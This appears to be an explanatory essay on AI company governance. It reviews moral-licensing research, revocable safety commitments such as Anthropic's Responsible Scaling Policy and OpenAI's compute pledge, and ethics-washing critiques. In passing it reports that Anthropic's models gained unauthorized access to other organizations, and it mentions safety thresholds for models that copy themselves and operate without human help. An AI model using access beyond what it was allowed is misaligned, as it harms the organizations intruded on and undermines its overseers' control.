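Psychologists explain licensing in two ways. The theory of moral credits holds that people treat good deeds like bank deposits, which they can spend on later misdeeds. They still think the misdeed is wrong, much as a traveler who buys a carbon offset knows that the flight pollutes. The theory of moral credentials holds that a good deed changes how people interpret later behavior. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an old study of restaurants that had dress codes. Staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. Having enforced the rule once, they could be confident that enforcing it again would look fair rather than racist.

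An AI executive relying on credits would think a launch was too hasty but that her company had earned some leeway. With credentials, she would not see the launch as hasty, because careful people with a good governance structure had approved it. Credentials are the more worrying possibility for a company, because credits eventually run out and someone using them at least knows that something is wrong.

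The idea of moral credentials comes from Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In their main hiring experiment, 132 Princeton students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. Four applicants were White men. The fifth, who clearly had the best record, was a White woman or a Black man for some students and another White man for the others.

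The students then considered another job, in a setting that gave them an excuse to discriminate. Some read about a job selling cement to building foremen and rated whether it suited a man or a woman better. Others read about a police force with racist officers and rated whether the job suited a White or a Black recruit better. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher scores favored the man or the White recruit. Students who had earlier been offered a female or Black star applicant averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the others.

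These students had given up nothing by hiring the best applicant, and the choice was little evidence of their attitudes, yet it seemed to reassure them. Monin and Miller compared this to tokenism, where an organization points to a few minority employees as proof that it is fair. They also argued that credentials make people more comfortable acting on a motive they already have, rather than giving them a new one. If so, a mission lock could license a reckless launch only when somebody already wanted one, which is likely when billions of dollars depend on it.

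Monin and Miller also tested whether credentials reassure people about how they look to others or about who they are. In another experiment, some students did the second task for a new experimenter who did not know whom they had chosen to hire in the first. They favored the White recruit almost as strongly (4.8) as students who kept the same experimenter (4.9), while students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by affecting how people see themselves. But the experiment had only 30 participants across three groups, so it is weak evidence.

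### Why a commitment might do the opposite

Older psychological theories predict that good deeds lead to more good deeds. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they value partly by observing their own behavior. Someone who volunteers at a shelter may conclude that she is generous and then act that way. Anthropic's founders might similarly have become more cautious by giving up some of their power for the sake of caution.

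*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2015) reviews explanations for why a good deed sometimes leads people to keep behaving well (consistency) and sometimes makes them feel free to behave worse (licensing). Consistency seems more likely when people think abstractly about how the deed reflects their values, and licensing when they think concretely about what they have achieved. A related idea is that people relax if they see a good deed as progress toward a goal, but persist if they see it as a sign of commitment to the goal. Cost may also matter, since some experiments found licensing after good deeds that were free and consistency after expensive ones.

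If these explanations are right, executives who see their mission lock as a problem solved would be at more risk of misconduct than those who see it as a promise they still have to keep. Becoming a public benefit corporation, which requires little sacrifice from a young company, would be more likely to license misconduct than giving up control of the board. None of this is well established, however. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) tested the conditions that theorists had proposed and found no evidence that any of them mattered.

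### How the evidence has held up

Blanken and her colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average licensing effect of 0.31, measured in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no effect.

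The effect is modest, and the studies were too small to measure it well. They averaged 81 participants, but a simple two-group experiment needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Published studies also tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that researchers or journals had set aside disappointing results.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for those missing results. They started with the data from a later meta-analysis, where they found some errors, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded as more than 3. They then applied two corrections for publication bias.

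Small studies are imprecise, so they reach statistical significance only if they happen to find a large effect. When journals prefer significant results, the small studies in print will therefore report larger effects than the big ones. In one correction, Kuper and Bott fitted a line through this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and got −0.05, or essentially nothing. In the other, they estimated how likely a null result was to be published, adjusted for the ones that probably had not been, and got 0.18. They thought −0.05 could be too low and 0.18 might be too high.

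Large replications have mostly found little or no licensing. Many laboratories together repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 people and found an effect of only about 0.15. Xiao and colleagues repeated the hiring experiment with 932 Americans online and found almost no effect in the police scenario (0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom they counted). In the cement scenario, people with credentials were less inclined to favor a man (−0.38 to −0.50).

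The failure to replicate may partly reflect changing attitudes. Štěpán Bahník, whose review of the replication appears in Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, suggested that students twenty years earlier may have felt they were hiring the star applicant despite her sex or his race, while participants today may feel they are hiring the applicant because of it. That could explain why this task no longer works, but it would not explain failures in studies of charity or the environment.

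*Moral Licensing*, a conference presentation by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), describes the broadest check of the effect so far. To avoid picking easy targets, the researchers drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. They published their methods and planned analyses in advance. Of the 25 findings in their main analysis, 73% had originally shown licensing and 4% had shown consistency. In the replications, two findings (8%) showed licensing, one of them only marginally significant, while 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither.

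Those numbers make it hard to treat licensing as a general law of human behavior. But Donnelly and colleagues could repeat only experiments that work online, where participants usually sit alone at a screen. If licensing depends on having an audience, these replications could have missed it.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, is stronger when other people are watching. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and recorded whether others could see what the participants decided. The average effect was 0.65 when participants knew that somebody was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After correction for publication bias, these figures fell to 0.51 and about zero. They think that people who have established a good reputation can behave slightly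 worse without losing it, and so try less hard.

This could explain why so many online replications failed, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 11 results, from 546 people, came from experiments where participants were clearly being watched, and the corrected estimate for them could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. Those experiments may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to being watched. A large experiment that randomly assigned people to be watched or not would be much more convincing.

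If Rotella and colleagues are right, a company's public decisions are more vulnerable to licensing than its private ones. Executives announce launches, for example, but few outsiders learn how long a team had for testing. But the observers in these experiments had usually just met the participants and saw only a couple of decisions. Journalists, regulators and former employees follow AI companies for years, so they may be harder to satisfy with one good deed.

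### From people to companies

A company's good deeds could make its employees, its leaders or both feel entitled to misbehave. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2020) studied employees. List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people online, who did not know they were in an experiment, to transcribe images, and introduced some of them to the employer's charitable program. They paid part of the wage in advance, so a worker could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

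Introducing the charitable program raised the number of workers who shirked by 24%. For example, if 25 in every 100 workers would have shirked without the program, 31 would have shirked with it. An earlier version of the paper, which described more than 3,000 workers, reported a 20% increase, so the exact figure depends on the data used.

This is some of the better evidence for licensing because the workers were doing a paid job rather than responding to a hypothetical scenario. List and Momeni say the overall pattern of results fits licensing. But the workers had not done the good deed themselves, and they may have guessed that a generous employer would not check their work. They were also temporary workers cheating a company they barely knew. An engineer who has spent four years at an AI laboratory is in a very different position, and if she cuts corners on safety, she may harm strangers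 rather than her employer.

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied 49 Fortune 500 companies and found that those with a better record of social responsibility were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public. Ormiston and Wong explain this by suggesting that responsible conduct earns leaders moral credit, which they then draw on when they treat employees, customers or others who depend on the company badly.

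Forty-nine companies is a small sample, and their good deeds were not randomly assigned. Large, well-known companies attract both praise and criticism, so they may have more good deeds and more misconduct on record. A chief executive who talks a lot about morality also invites scrutiny from journalists, who may uncover more misconduct even if the company has committed no more than others.

*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a conceptual review, describes how Enron built up moral credit through philanthropy before its accounting fraud. But a company already committing fraud has an obvious reason to give to charity, and Enron might have been just as dishonest if it had given nothing.

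Companies may also do good because they have done harm, or expect to. Kotchen and Moon (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that those that did more harm went on to do more good, especially in industries under close public scrutiny. Companies with environmental problems tended to make up for them with environmental programs, but those with governance problems mostly compensated in other areas rather than by improving their governance.

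That exception is relevant to OpenAI, whose chairman described its nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. If the company's supervision of its models has failed, giving more grants would not fix that, however much good they do.

Kotchen and Moon's sample is far larger than Ormiston and Wong's but has a similar weakness. If companies alternate between good and bad conduct, a researcher can find licensing or compensation depending on where she starts in the sequence. The motive is also hard to see from outside, because a company that improves after a scandal may be seeking forgiveness or may have learned from its mistakes.

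*The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist, such as declining to hire a Black applicant, first tried to show that they were not racist. A company that planned to take large risks would likewise have a reason to adopt an admirable structure beforehand. But these were laboratory experiments, and many others from the same period later failed to replicate. A company that sincerely worried about its own future conduct would also adopt the same structure.

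### When observers forgive

A good record can also affect the people who judge a company, even if it has no effect on anyone inside. *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) found that whether observers excused a wrongdoer who had done good before depended on how clear the wrong was and whether it concerned the same moral issue as the good deed.

| | Good deed on the same issue | Good deed on a different issue |
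|---|---|---|
| Blatant wrong | Not excused, because it looks hypocritical | Excused to some degree |
| Ambiguous wrong | Excused to some degree, because it looks less like a wrong | Excused to some degree, though it looks no different |

Participants were more forgiving of a sexual harasser if he had campaigned against teenage drug use, but not if he had campaigned against sexual harassment. When it was unclear whether a man's behavior was harassment, having campaigned against harassment did help him, because people gave him the benefit of the doubt.

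A mission lock adopted for safety concerns the same issue as a safety failure. Effron and Monin's results therefore suggest that the lock would not protect a company whose executives knowingly released a model that helped terrorists, but might help one whose role in an accident was unclear. Many AI incidents are unclear to outsiders. When OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity in June 2026 and let the evaluation continue, they might have been negligent, or they might have made a reasonable judgment about a possible false alarm. People who think OpenAI has strong safety oversight will probably lean toward the kinder reading, even if they don't know whether the oversight worked that day.

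These experiments used short stories about individuals, and people may judge corporations more harshly. Most of the failed replications tested whether good deeds change a person's own behavior, not whether observers forgive, so they count less against the findings on forgiveness. Whether observers ought to blame a well-governed company less is a separate moral question.

Investors show a similar leniency. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, examined 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Share prices held up better when the accused company had a record of activities that benefited society at large. Activities aimed at the company's trading partners gave no such protection. They compare this protection to insurance. On their account, people who believe that a company means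 well are more likely to blame a bad event on a mistake than on bad character.

A smaller fall in the share price doesn't prove that anybody forgave the company. Investors may have expected a more lenient judge or a smaller fine, or companies with good records may have committed less serious misconduct. It is also unclear how a mission lock would fit into this scheme. The OpenAI Foundation's grants resemble the activities that protected companies, but a trust that elects directors is neither charity nor a favor to trading partners.

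Forgiveness of this kind could make misconduct more likely by reducing what it costs the company, even if moral licensing has no effect on executives. Suppose extra testing costs $600 million and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. If an incident would reduce an ordinary company's value by $15 billion, the testing saves shareholders $750 million on average, more than it costs. If a good reputation halved that loss, the testing would save only $375 million, and a company that cared only about its share price would skip it.

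### When observers punish hypocrisy

A good reputation can also increase the penalty for misconduct. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites mainly because hypocrites mislead them. Someone who condemns a kind of behavior implies that she does not engage in it. In the paper's experiments, condemning bad behavior persuaded people of the speaker's goodness more effectively than directly claiming to behave well. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied about their own conduct.

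The most informative experiment tested honest hypocrites, who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants did not think badly of them, although their actions contradicted their stated values as much as those of ordinary hypocrites. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not improve participants' judgments. People therefore seem to object to the false impression that hypocrites give, rather than to their inconsistency.

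This theory helps explain why people react so differently to the same AI company. Anthropic tells investors that its technology may threaten humanity and builds it anyway. People who take this as a frank admission may think the company is wrong, but they have little reason to feel deceived. Those who understood Anthropic's governance as a promise not to take such risks have more reason to call it hypocritical. On this theory, a company can reduce the penalty by specifying what its structure cannot prevent. Anthropic could say, for instance, that its trustees cannot halt a launch themselves.

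Admitting a danger in general terms may not be enough. If a company warns that AI could be catastrophic but conceals that its own testers objected to a particular model, it still misleads people about what they care about. The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus would then be closer to the unrelated confession, which did not help hypocrites.

Forgiveness and the hypocrisy penalty can both apply to one incident as the facts come out. Observers may give a company with a safety board the benefit of the doubt in the first week, then condemn it as hypocritical when they learn that executives hid the problem from the board. A company that foresaw this would have a reason to tell its board about problems early, but also a reason to keep the facts unclear.

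### What one can say about AI companies

None of these studies involved an AI company, so the claim that a mission lock makes one reckless is speculation, and the general evidence gives it little support. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of moral licensing on individuals is between zero and small. Companies also make decisions in groups, which include people who joined long after the company adopted the lock and have no reason to feel proud of it.

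Anecdotes cannot settle whether licensing or consistency is the stronger effect, because even a single company's record can be cited as evidence for either. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which fits licensing, but its dispute with the Pentagon fits consistency. Competition explains the withdrawn promise at least as well as licensing does, since rivals without Anthropic's structure were under the same pressure.

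The case that mission locks influence outsiders is stronger. Effron and Monin's results suggest that a lock helps a company most when nobody can tell whether it did wrong, which is common in a technical field where the company holds most of the evidence. Anyone judging an incident can guard against this by finding out what the trustees or the safety committee knew and did before considering the governance structure itself.

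An AI company could test for licensing among its own staff at little cost. It could give employees the same safety report on an invented model, remind half of them beforehand about the company's trust or safety committee, and ask everyone whether the launch should go ahead. Some employees would answer privately, while others would know that colleagues could see their answers. If licensing among people being watched is as strong as Rotella and colleagues estimate, the company would need about 120 employees in the observed group for an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, it would need nearly 1,000 in that group.

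## Does a commitment that can be revoked show good faith?

Executives can restrict their own future choices to resist a temptation they foresee, or only to win others' trust. This is called self-binding. AI companies have made many safety promises that look like self-binding, but they can usually withdraw these promises themselves.

### Resisting temptation and winning trust

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person who expects to behave irrationally might want fewer options. A smoker who fears a relapse might give a friend $1,000 to keep if he smokes again.

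Elster later doubted that constitutions work this way. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. He also thought a constitution might not bind anyone, because a society has nobody outside it to enforce one. A company is in a better position, since it can give power to a court or a trust. But its founders may also be binding other people, such as the executives who succeed them.

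The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how self-binding influences others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he explained that a general might burn the bridge behind his own army to show the enemy that he cannot retreat, even if he has no fear of losing his nerve. Schelling also pointed out that a company benefits when others can sue it, because few would lend to a borrower they couldn't hold to a contract.

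Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an action is good evidence of a hidden quality. Employers cannot directly see how able an applicant is, and they can infer something about ability from a degree only if able people find it easier to earn one. Similarly, a safety promise is informative only if it is easier for a sincere company to make than for an insincere one.

A company can gain trust from a promise as long as outsiders expect it to hold, but the promise protects the company against temptation only if it actually holds.

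### When would an insincere company make a promise?

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cost of backing out. Suppose an insincere company wants a reputation for caution but would break its promise whenever that paid. The promise brings a reputational gain *R*. There is a chance *q* that the company will later be tempted to defect, which would earn it *b*, and revoking the promise would cost it *c*. If temptation comes, the company either revokes the promise and pays *c* or keeps it and gives up *b*, whichever is cheaper. It therefore makes the promise if

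*R* > *q* × min(*b*, *c*).

Let *R* be $5 billion, *q* be 0.5 and *b* be $40 billion.

| Cost of revoking | Expected cost of the promise | Would an insincere company make it? | What would it do if tempted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $2 billion | Yes | Revoke |
| $30 billion | $15 billion | No | Revoke |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | No | Keep the promise |

An insincere company has no reason to make the promise if revoking it would cost more than $10 billion. But a company tempted to revoke the promise will keep it only if revoking it would cost more than $40 billion. A promise that costs $30 billion to revoke is therefore good evidence that the people who made it were sincere, but it would not restrain less sincere successors.

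In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere and 100 insincere companies, an observer who knows nothing else should give any company a 50% chance of being sincere. If companies would lose little by revoking the promise, perhaps 90 of the sincere ones and 80 of the insincere ones make it. Seeing a company make the promise should then raise the observer's estimate to only 53% (90 out of 170). If companies would lose a lot by revoking it, and 90 sincere companies but only 20 insincere ones make it, her estimate should rise to 82% (90 out of 110).

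The second calculation gives a slightly high estimate, because a heavy penalty for revoking the promise also discourages sincere companies that worry they chose the wrong rule. If half of the sincere companies made the promise, the estimate would rise only to 71%.

The reputational gain also depends on how much outsiders think revoking the commitment would cost. If they think it would cost $30 billion when it would really cost $4 billion, an insincere company can earn more trust than its promise deserves.

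### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's standards for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model reached Level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each level required safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever it lacked the safeguards those models required.

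The promise to pause looked strict. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that its own models could acceptably be dangerous if other companies' models already were. It expected to loosen the promise substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, described the company as adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

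Anthropic's board could amend the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. The 2024 edition still described a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the company had by then widened the exception to this commitment. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then admit how dangerous AI had become and urge the American government to regulate it.

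Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general promise to pause.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain cases, described below |
| If competitors are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A possible reason to proceed, which the board and the Trust must approve if it plays a major role |
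| Safeguards for much more capable models | Define them in advance and meet them | Recommend them to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | Publish a risk report every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a significant lead over everyone else, or if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic cannot yet match their safety. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition is met. "Highly capable" also sets a high bar, since it covers models that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 safeguards, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July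 2026) still contains a section of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone."

Anthropic (2026) added that its tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the evidence was also too weak to make one that the risk was high. The federal government also showed little interest in safety rules, and some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Researchers at RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers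 as "currently not possible."

Williams and Freund write that the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force the company into a ruinous pause.

That temptation had become fairly concrete. One of the policy's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks, not to pause automatically, and the company had already published a similar report. Even so, outsiders could not easily tell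 whether Anthropic replaced the threshold because it was badly chosen or because it was inconvenient.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz makes the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly rather than violate the policy silently, but that it still broke promises other people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, rebuking someone who found the conditions for a pause unclear and calling them "very clear." Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

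Anthropic can reply that it always reserved the right to amend the policy, and since 2024 it had warned that competitors' behavior might lead it to lower its safeguards. But the 2024 exception applied when another company reached a dangerous threshold first, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach one.

Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for making the promise. This seems right. Someone who promises two friends the same spare room must disappoint one of them, and he owes that friend an apology even if he chooses well. The people with the strongest complaint against Anthropic are those who acted on its promise, for example by taking a job there or defending the company to skeptics.

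In the model's terms, the critics say that outsiders rewarded Anthropic as if revoking the promise would do the company great harm. Formally, revoking it took a board vote and a consultation. It also damaged Anthropic's reputation, but the damage was apparently bearable, since KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion when the company filed for its stock-market listing. Some researchers may have refused to work there or stopped trusting its other promises, which would not show up in the share price.

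The 2023 promise was therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it seemed. The safeguards that Anthropic built under the policy are better evidence, because they took work and the company kept them. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also paused some risky training in August 2026, even though it no longer had a general promise to do so.

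Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports. Eleven companies had published similar frameworks after Anthropic's first one, which makes the danger serious and also shows that a revocable promise can have considerable influence before anyone revokes it.

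### Promises that companies need not revoke

A company can also abandon a promise without saying so. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept this promise and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the announcement.

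Quartz noted that one of these people said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference. The promise also shrank relative to the company's needs, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that supply grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. These accounts came from anonymous sources, and OpenAI may have understood its promise differently. But an outsider could not have shown that OpenAI was in breach in any particular month, so the company had no need to revoke the promise.

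The promises that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 had a similar weakness. The eight commitments covered testing models before release, model security and public trust, but the first seven companies to sign limited them to models more powerful than any then available.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17%.

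A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But if outsiders can't see whether a company has kept a promise, they can't penalize it for breaking one. In the model, *c* should therefore be what the company would lose by abandoning its commitment in the way that harms it least, which may be quiet neglect rather than an announcement.

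### The case for being able to change one's mind

A permanent rule may do harm if the people who wrote it did not understand what they were regulating. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were mostly chatbots. It planned to apply level 3 safeguards to any model with certain abilities to copy itself, but later decided that those abilities did not justify them. It also required new tests every three months, then extended the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one led to rushed and less useful testing. If the company had made those rules permanent, it would have wasted effort that could have gone into better safeguards.

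These examples justify letting somebody correct a mistake, but not necessarily letting the company alone decide what counts as one. Even the people involved can find it hard to tell whether they are changing a commitment because they learned something or because they were tempted to weaken it. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company may have realized that stopping its own best engineers from stealing a model was impractical, that it could not meet the standard in time, or both.

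Several arrangements fall between a permanent rule and one the company can drop at will.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Dropping a promise just before the launch it would block | A company can give notice long before it needs to |
| Supermajority | Dropping a promise over the objections of a few directors | The directors may all have the same interests |
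| Outside consent | Dropping a promise on the company's judgment alone | The outsider may depend on the company or have other aims |
| Published reasons | Dropping a promise without explanation | The company can still go ahead |

A notice period reduces the gain from defecting. If a competitor will launch in two months, a company that has to wait six months gains little by withdrawing its promise. Anthropic can publish changes to its policy as late as the day they take effect. A six-month notice period would have kept its promise to pause in force until late August 2026. The promise would still have applied in July, when the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. It is unclear whether those incidents would have triggered a pause, but Anthropic would have had to explain why it did or did not pause.

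A supermajority requirement helps if the extra votes belong to people with a different outlook. On Anthropic's seven-seat board, the three directors whom the founders can choose and the jointly acceptable seventh director could change the policy by themselves. If a change required five votes, they would also need a vote from at least one of the three directors whom the Trust can choose freely.

Outside consent is the strongest of these protections, and Anthropic has adopted part of it. The Trust must approve a risk report if competitors' behavior plays a major role in the decision to proceed. In April 2026, the company also gave the trustees power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. But these powers come from a policy that the board can amend after consulting the Trust, without its consent. The board could remove the trustees' veto and then make the decision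 they would have vetoed. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring the Trust's consent for any amendment that reduces its powers or weakens a safeguard. The Trust itself may not be permanent, since KSL reported that the prospectus provides for the end of its special share to "preserve long-term flexibility."

Published reasons are the weakest protection, but they are easy to provide. Anthropic published its reasons in February 2026, so critics could compare them with what it had said in 2023. Nobody could make that kind of comparison for OpenAI's computing promise.

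### Who could release the company?

If someone promises to help a friend move house, the friend can release him from the promise. Anthropic made its promise to the public, and no one can release it on behalf of everyone a catastrophe might kill. Requiring all of them to agree would make the promise impossible to change, but if the company can release itself, the promise is little more than a statement of its current plans.

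An elected government has the best claim to act for the public, but it has its own interests, and most of the people at risk live in other countries. The companies that made commitments to the White House intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, so a legislature could in effect release the companies by passing a law. But in early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on military use, and it might have been glad to release the company from other promises too.

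OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general is a partial solution. It turned some promises to the public into promises to particular officials, who can object if the company breaks them. Schelling's argument suggests that an AI company could do the same with a promise to pause by signing a contract with an independent body that has the right to sue. That body would need funding that the company could not cut off and access to confidential test results, and it should have no stake in the launch. The contract could set out in advance what evidence would justify a release, and require the body to publish its decision.

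## How can outsiders tell a binding constraint from ethics-washing?

A company that sincerely wants supervision and one that only wants to look supervised can adopt the same charter, trust and safety committee. Outsiders can usually read the documents but rarely see the decisions. Critics who think a structure is mostly for show call it ethics-washing, a term that predates most of the structures they now apply it to.

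### Where the charge comes from

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a Cambridge conference that May. Wagner argued that policymakers who could not agree on laws were turning to ethics as a softer option, which let companies regulate themselves under a new name. He described a panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then at the center of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis, and Wagner reported that she blamed the British government.

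The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the experts the European Commission asked to draft ethics guidelines for AI, accused industry of ethics-washing. In an op-ed quoted in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), he wrote that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time." *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) reports that half of the group's 52 members came from companies or industry lobbies and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were assigned to list things Europe should never do with AI, and their list included research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and neither appears in the final text. Metzinger (2019) told a panel at the European Parliament that the guidelines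 no longer contained any non-negotiable limits.

Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Industry was not behind every deletion, since two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group cut a section on long-term risks such as superintelligent systems. The best evidence for Metzinger's claim about delay is that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. The European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024, so the ethics work did not prevent regulation, though it may have postponed it.

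Google's outside ethics council could offer its views but had no power over any product. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members on March 26, 2019, and promised four meetings that year. Within a week, one member had declined to join and Google staff had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Google ended the council on April 4 by adding a note to the blog post that had announced it.

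By 2020, some critics were dismissing almost anything a technology company called ethics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argued that they were confusing moral philosophy with the boards and schemes companies had set up in its name, and so were giving up a good way of comparing policies. Her argument is hard to dispute, since anyone who accuses a company of ethics-washing is relying on a moral view about what the company should have done. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars and found considerable variation in how firms used ethics, so a single verdict on all of them would be wrong about some.

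Critics have since turned from principles and councils to corporate structure. De Brún and Satija describe public benefit status, including Anthropic's, as a mirage that helps companies avoid regulation. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, called it "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing." His leading example was xAI, which had built a polluting supercomputer near a mostly Black neighborhood in Memphis. But xAI had given up its benefit status more than a year before he wrote. The error spoils the example but supports his broader point, because xAI was still getting some of the reputation that comes with the status. His claim that the status helps companies escape oversight is harder to support, because Google and Meta don't have it and Congress has not regulated them any more strictly.

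### The missing word in OpenAI's mission

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission on its tax form for 2024, along with a promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It kept the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity." A scholar of nonprofit accountability discovered the changes and, in The Conversation, took them as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

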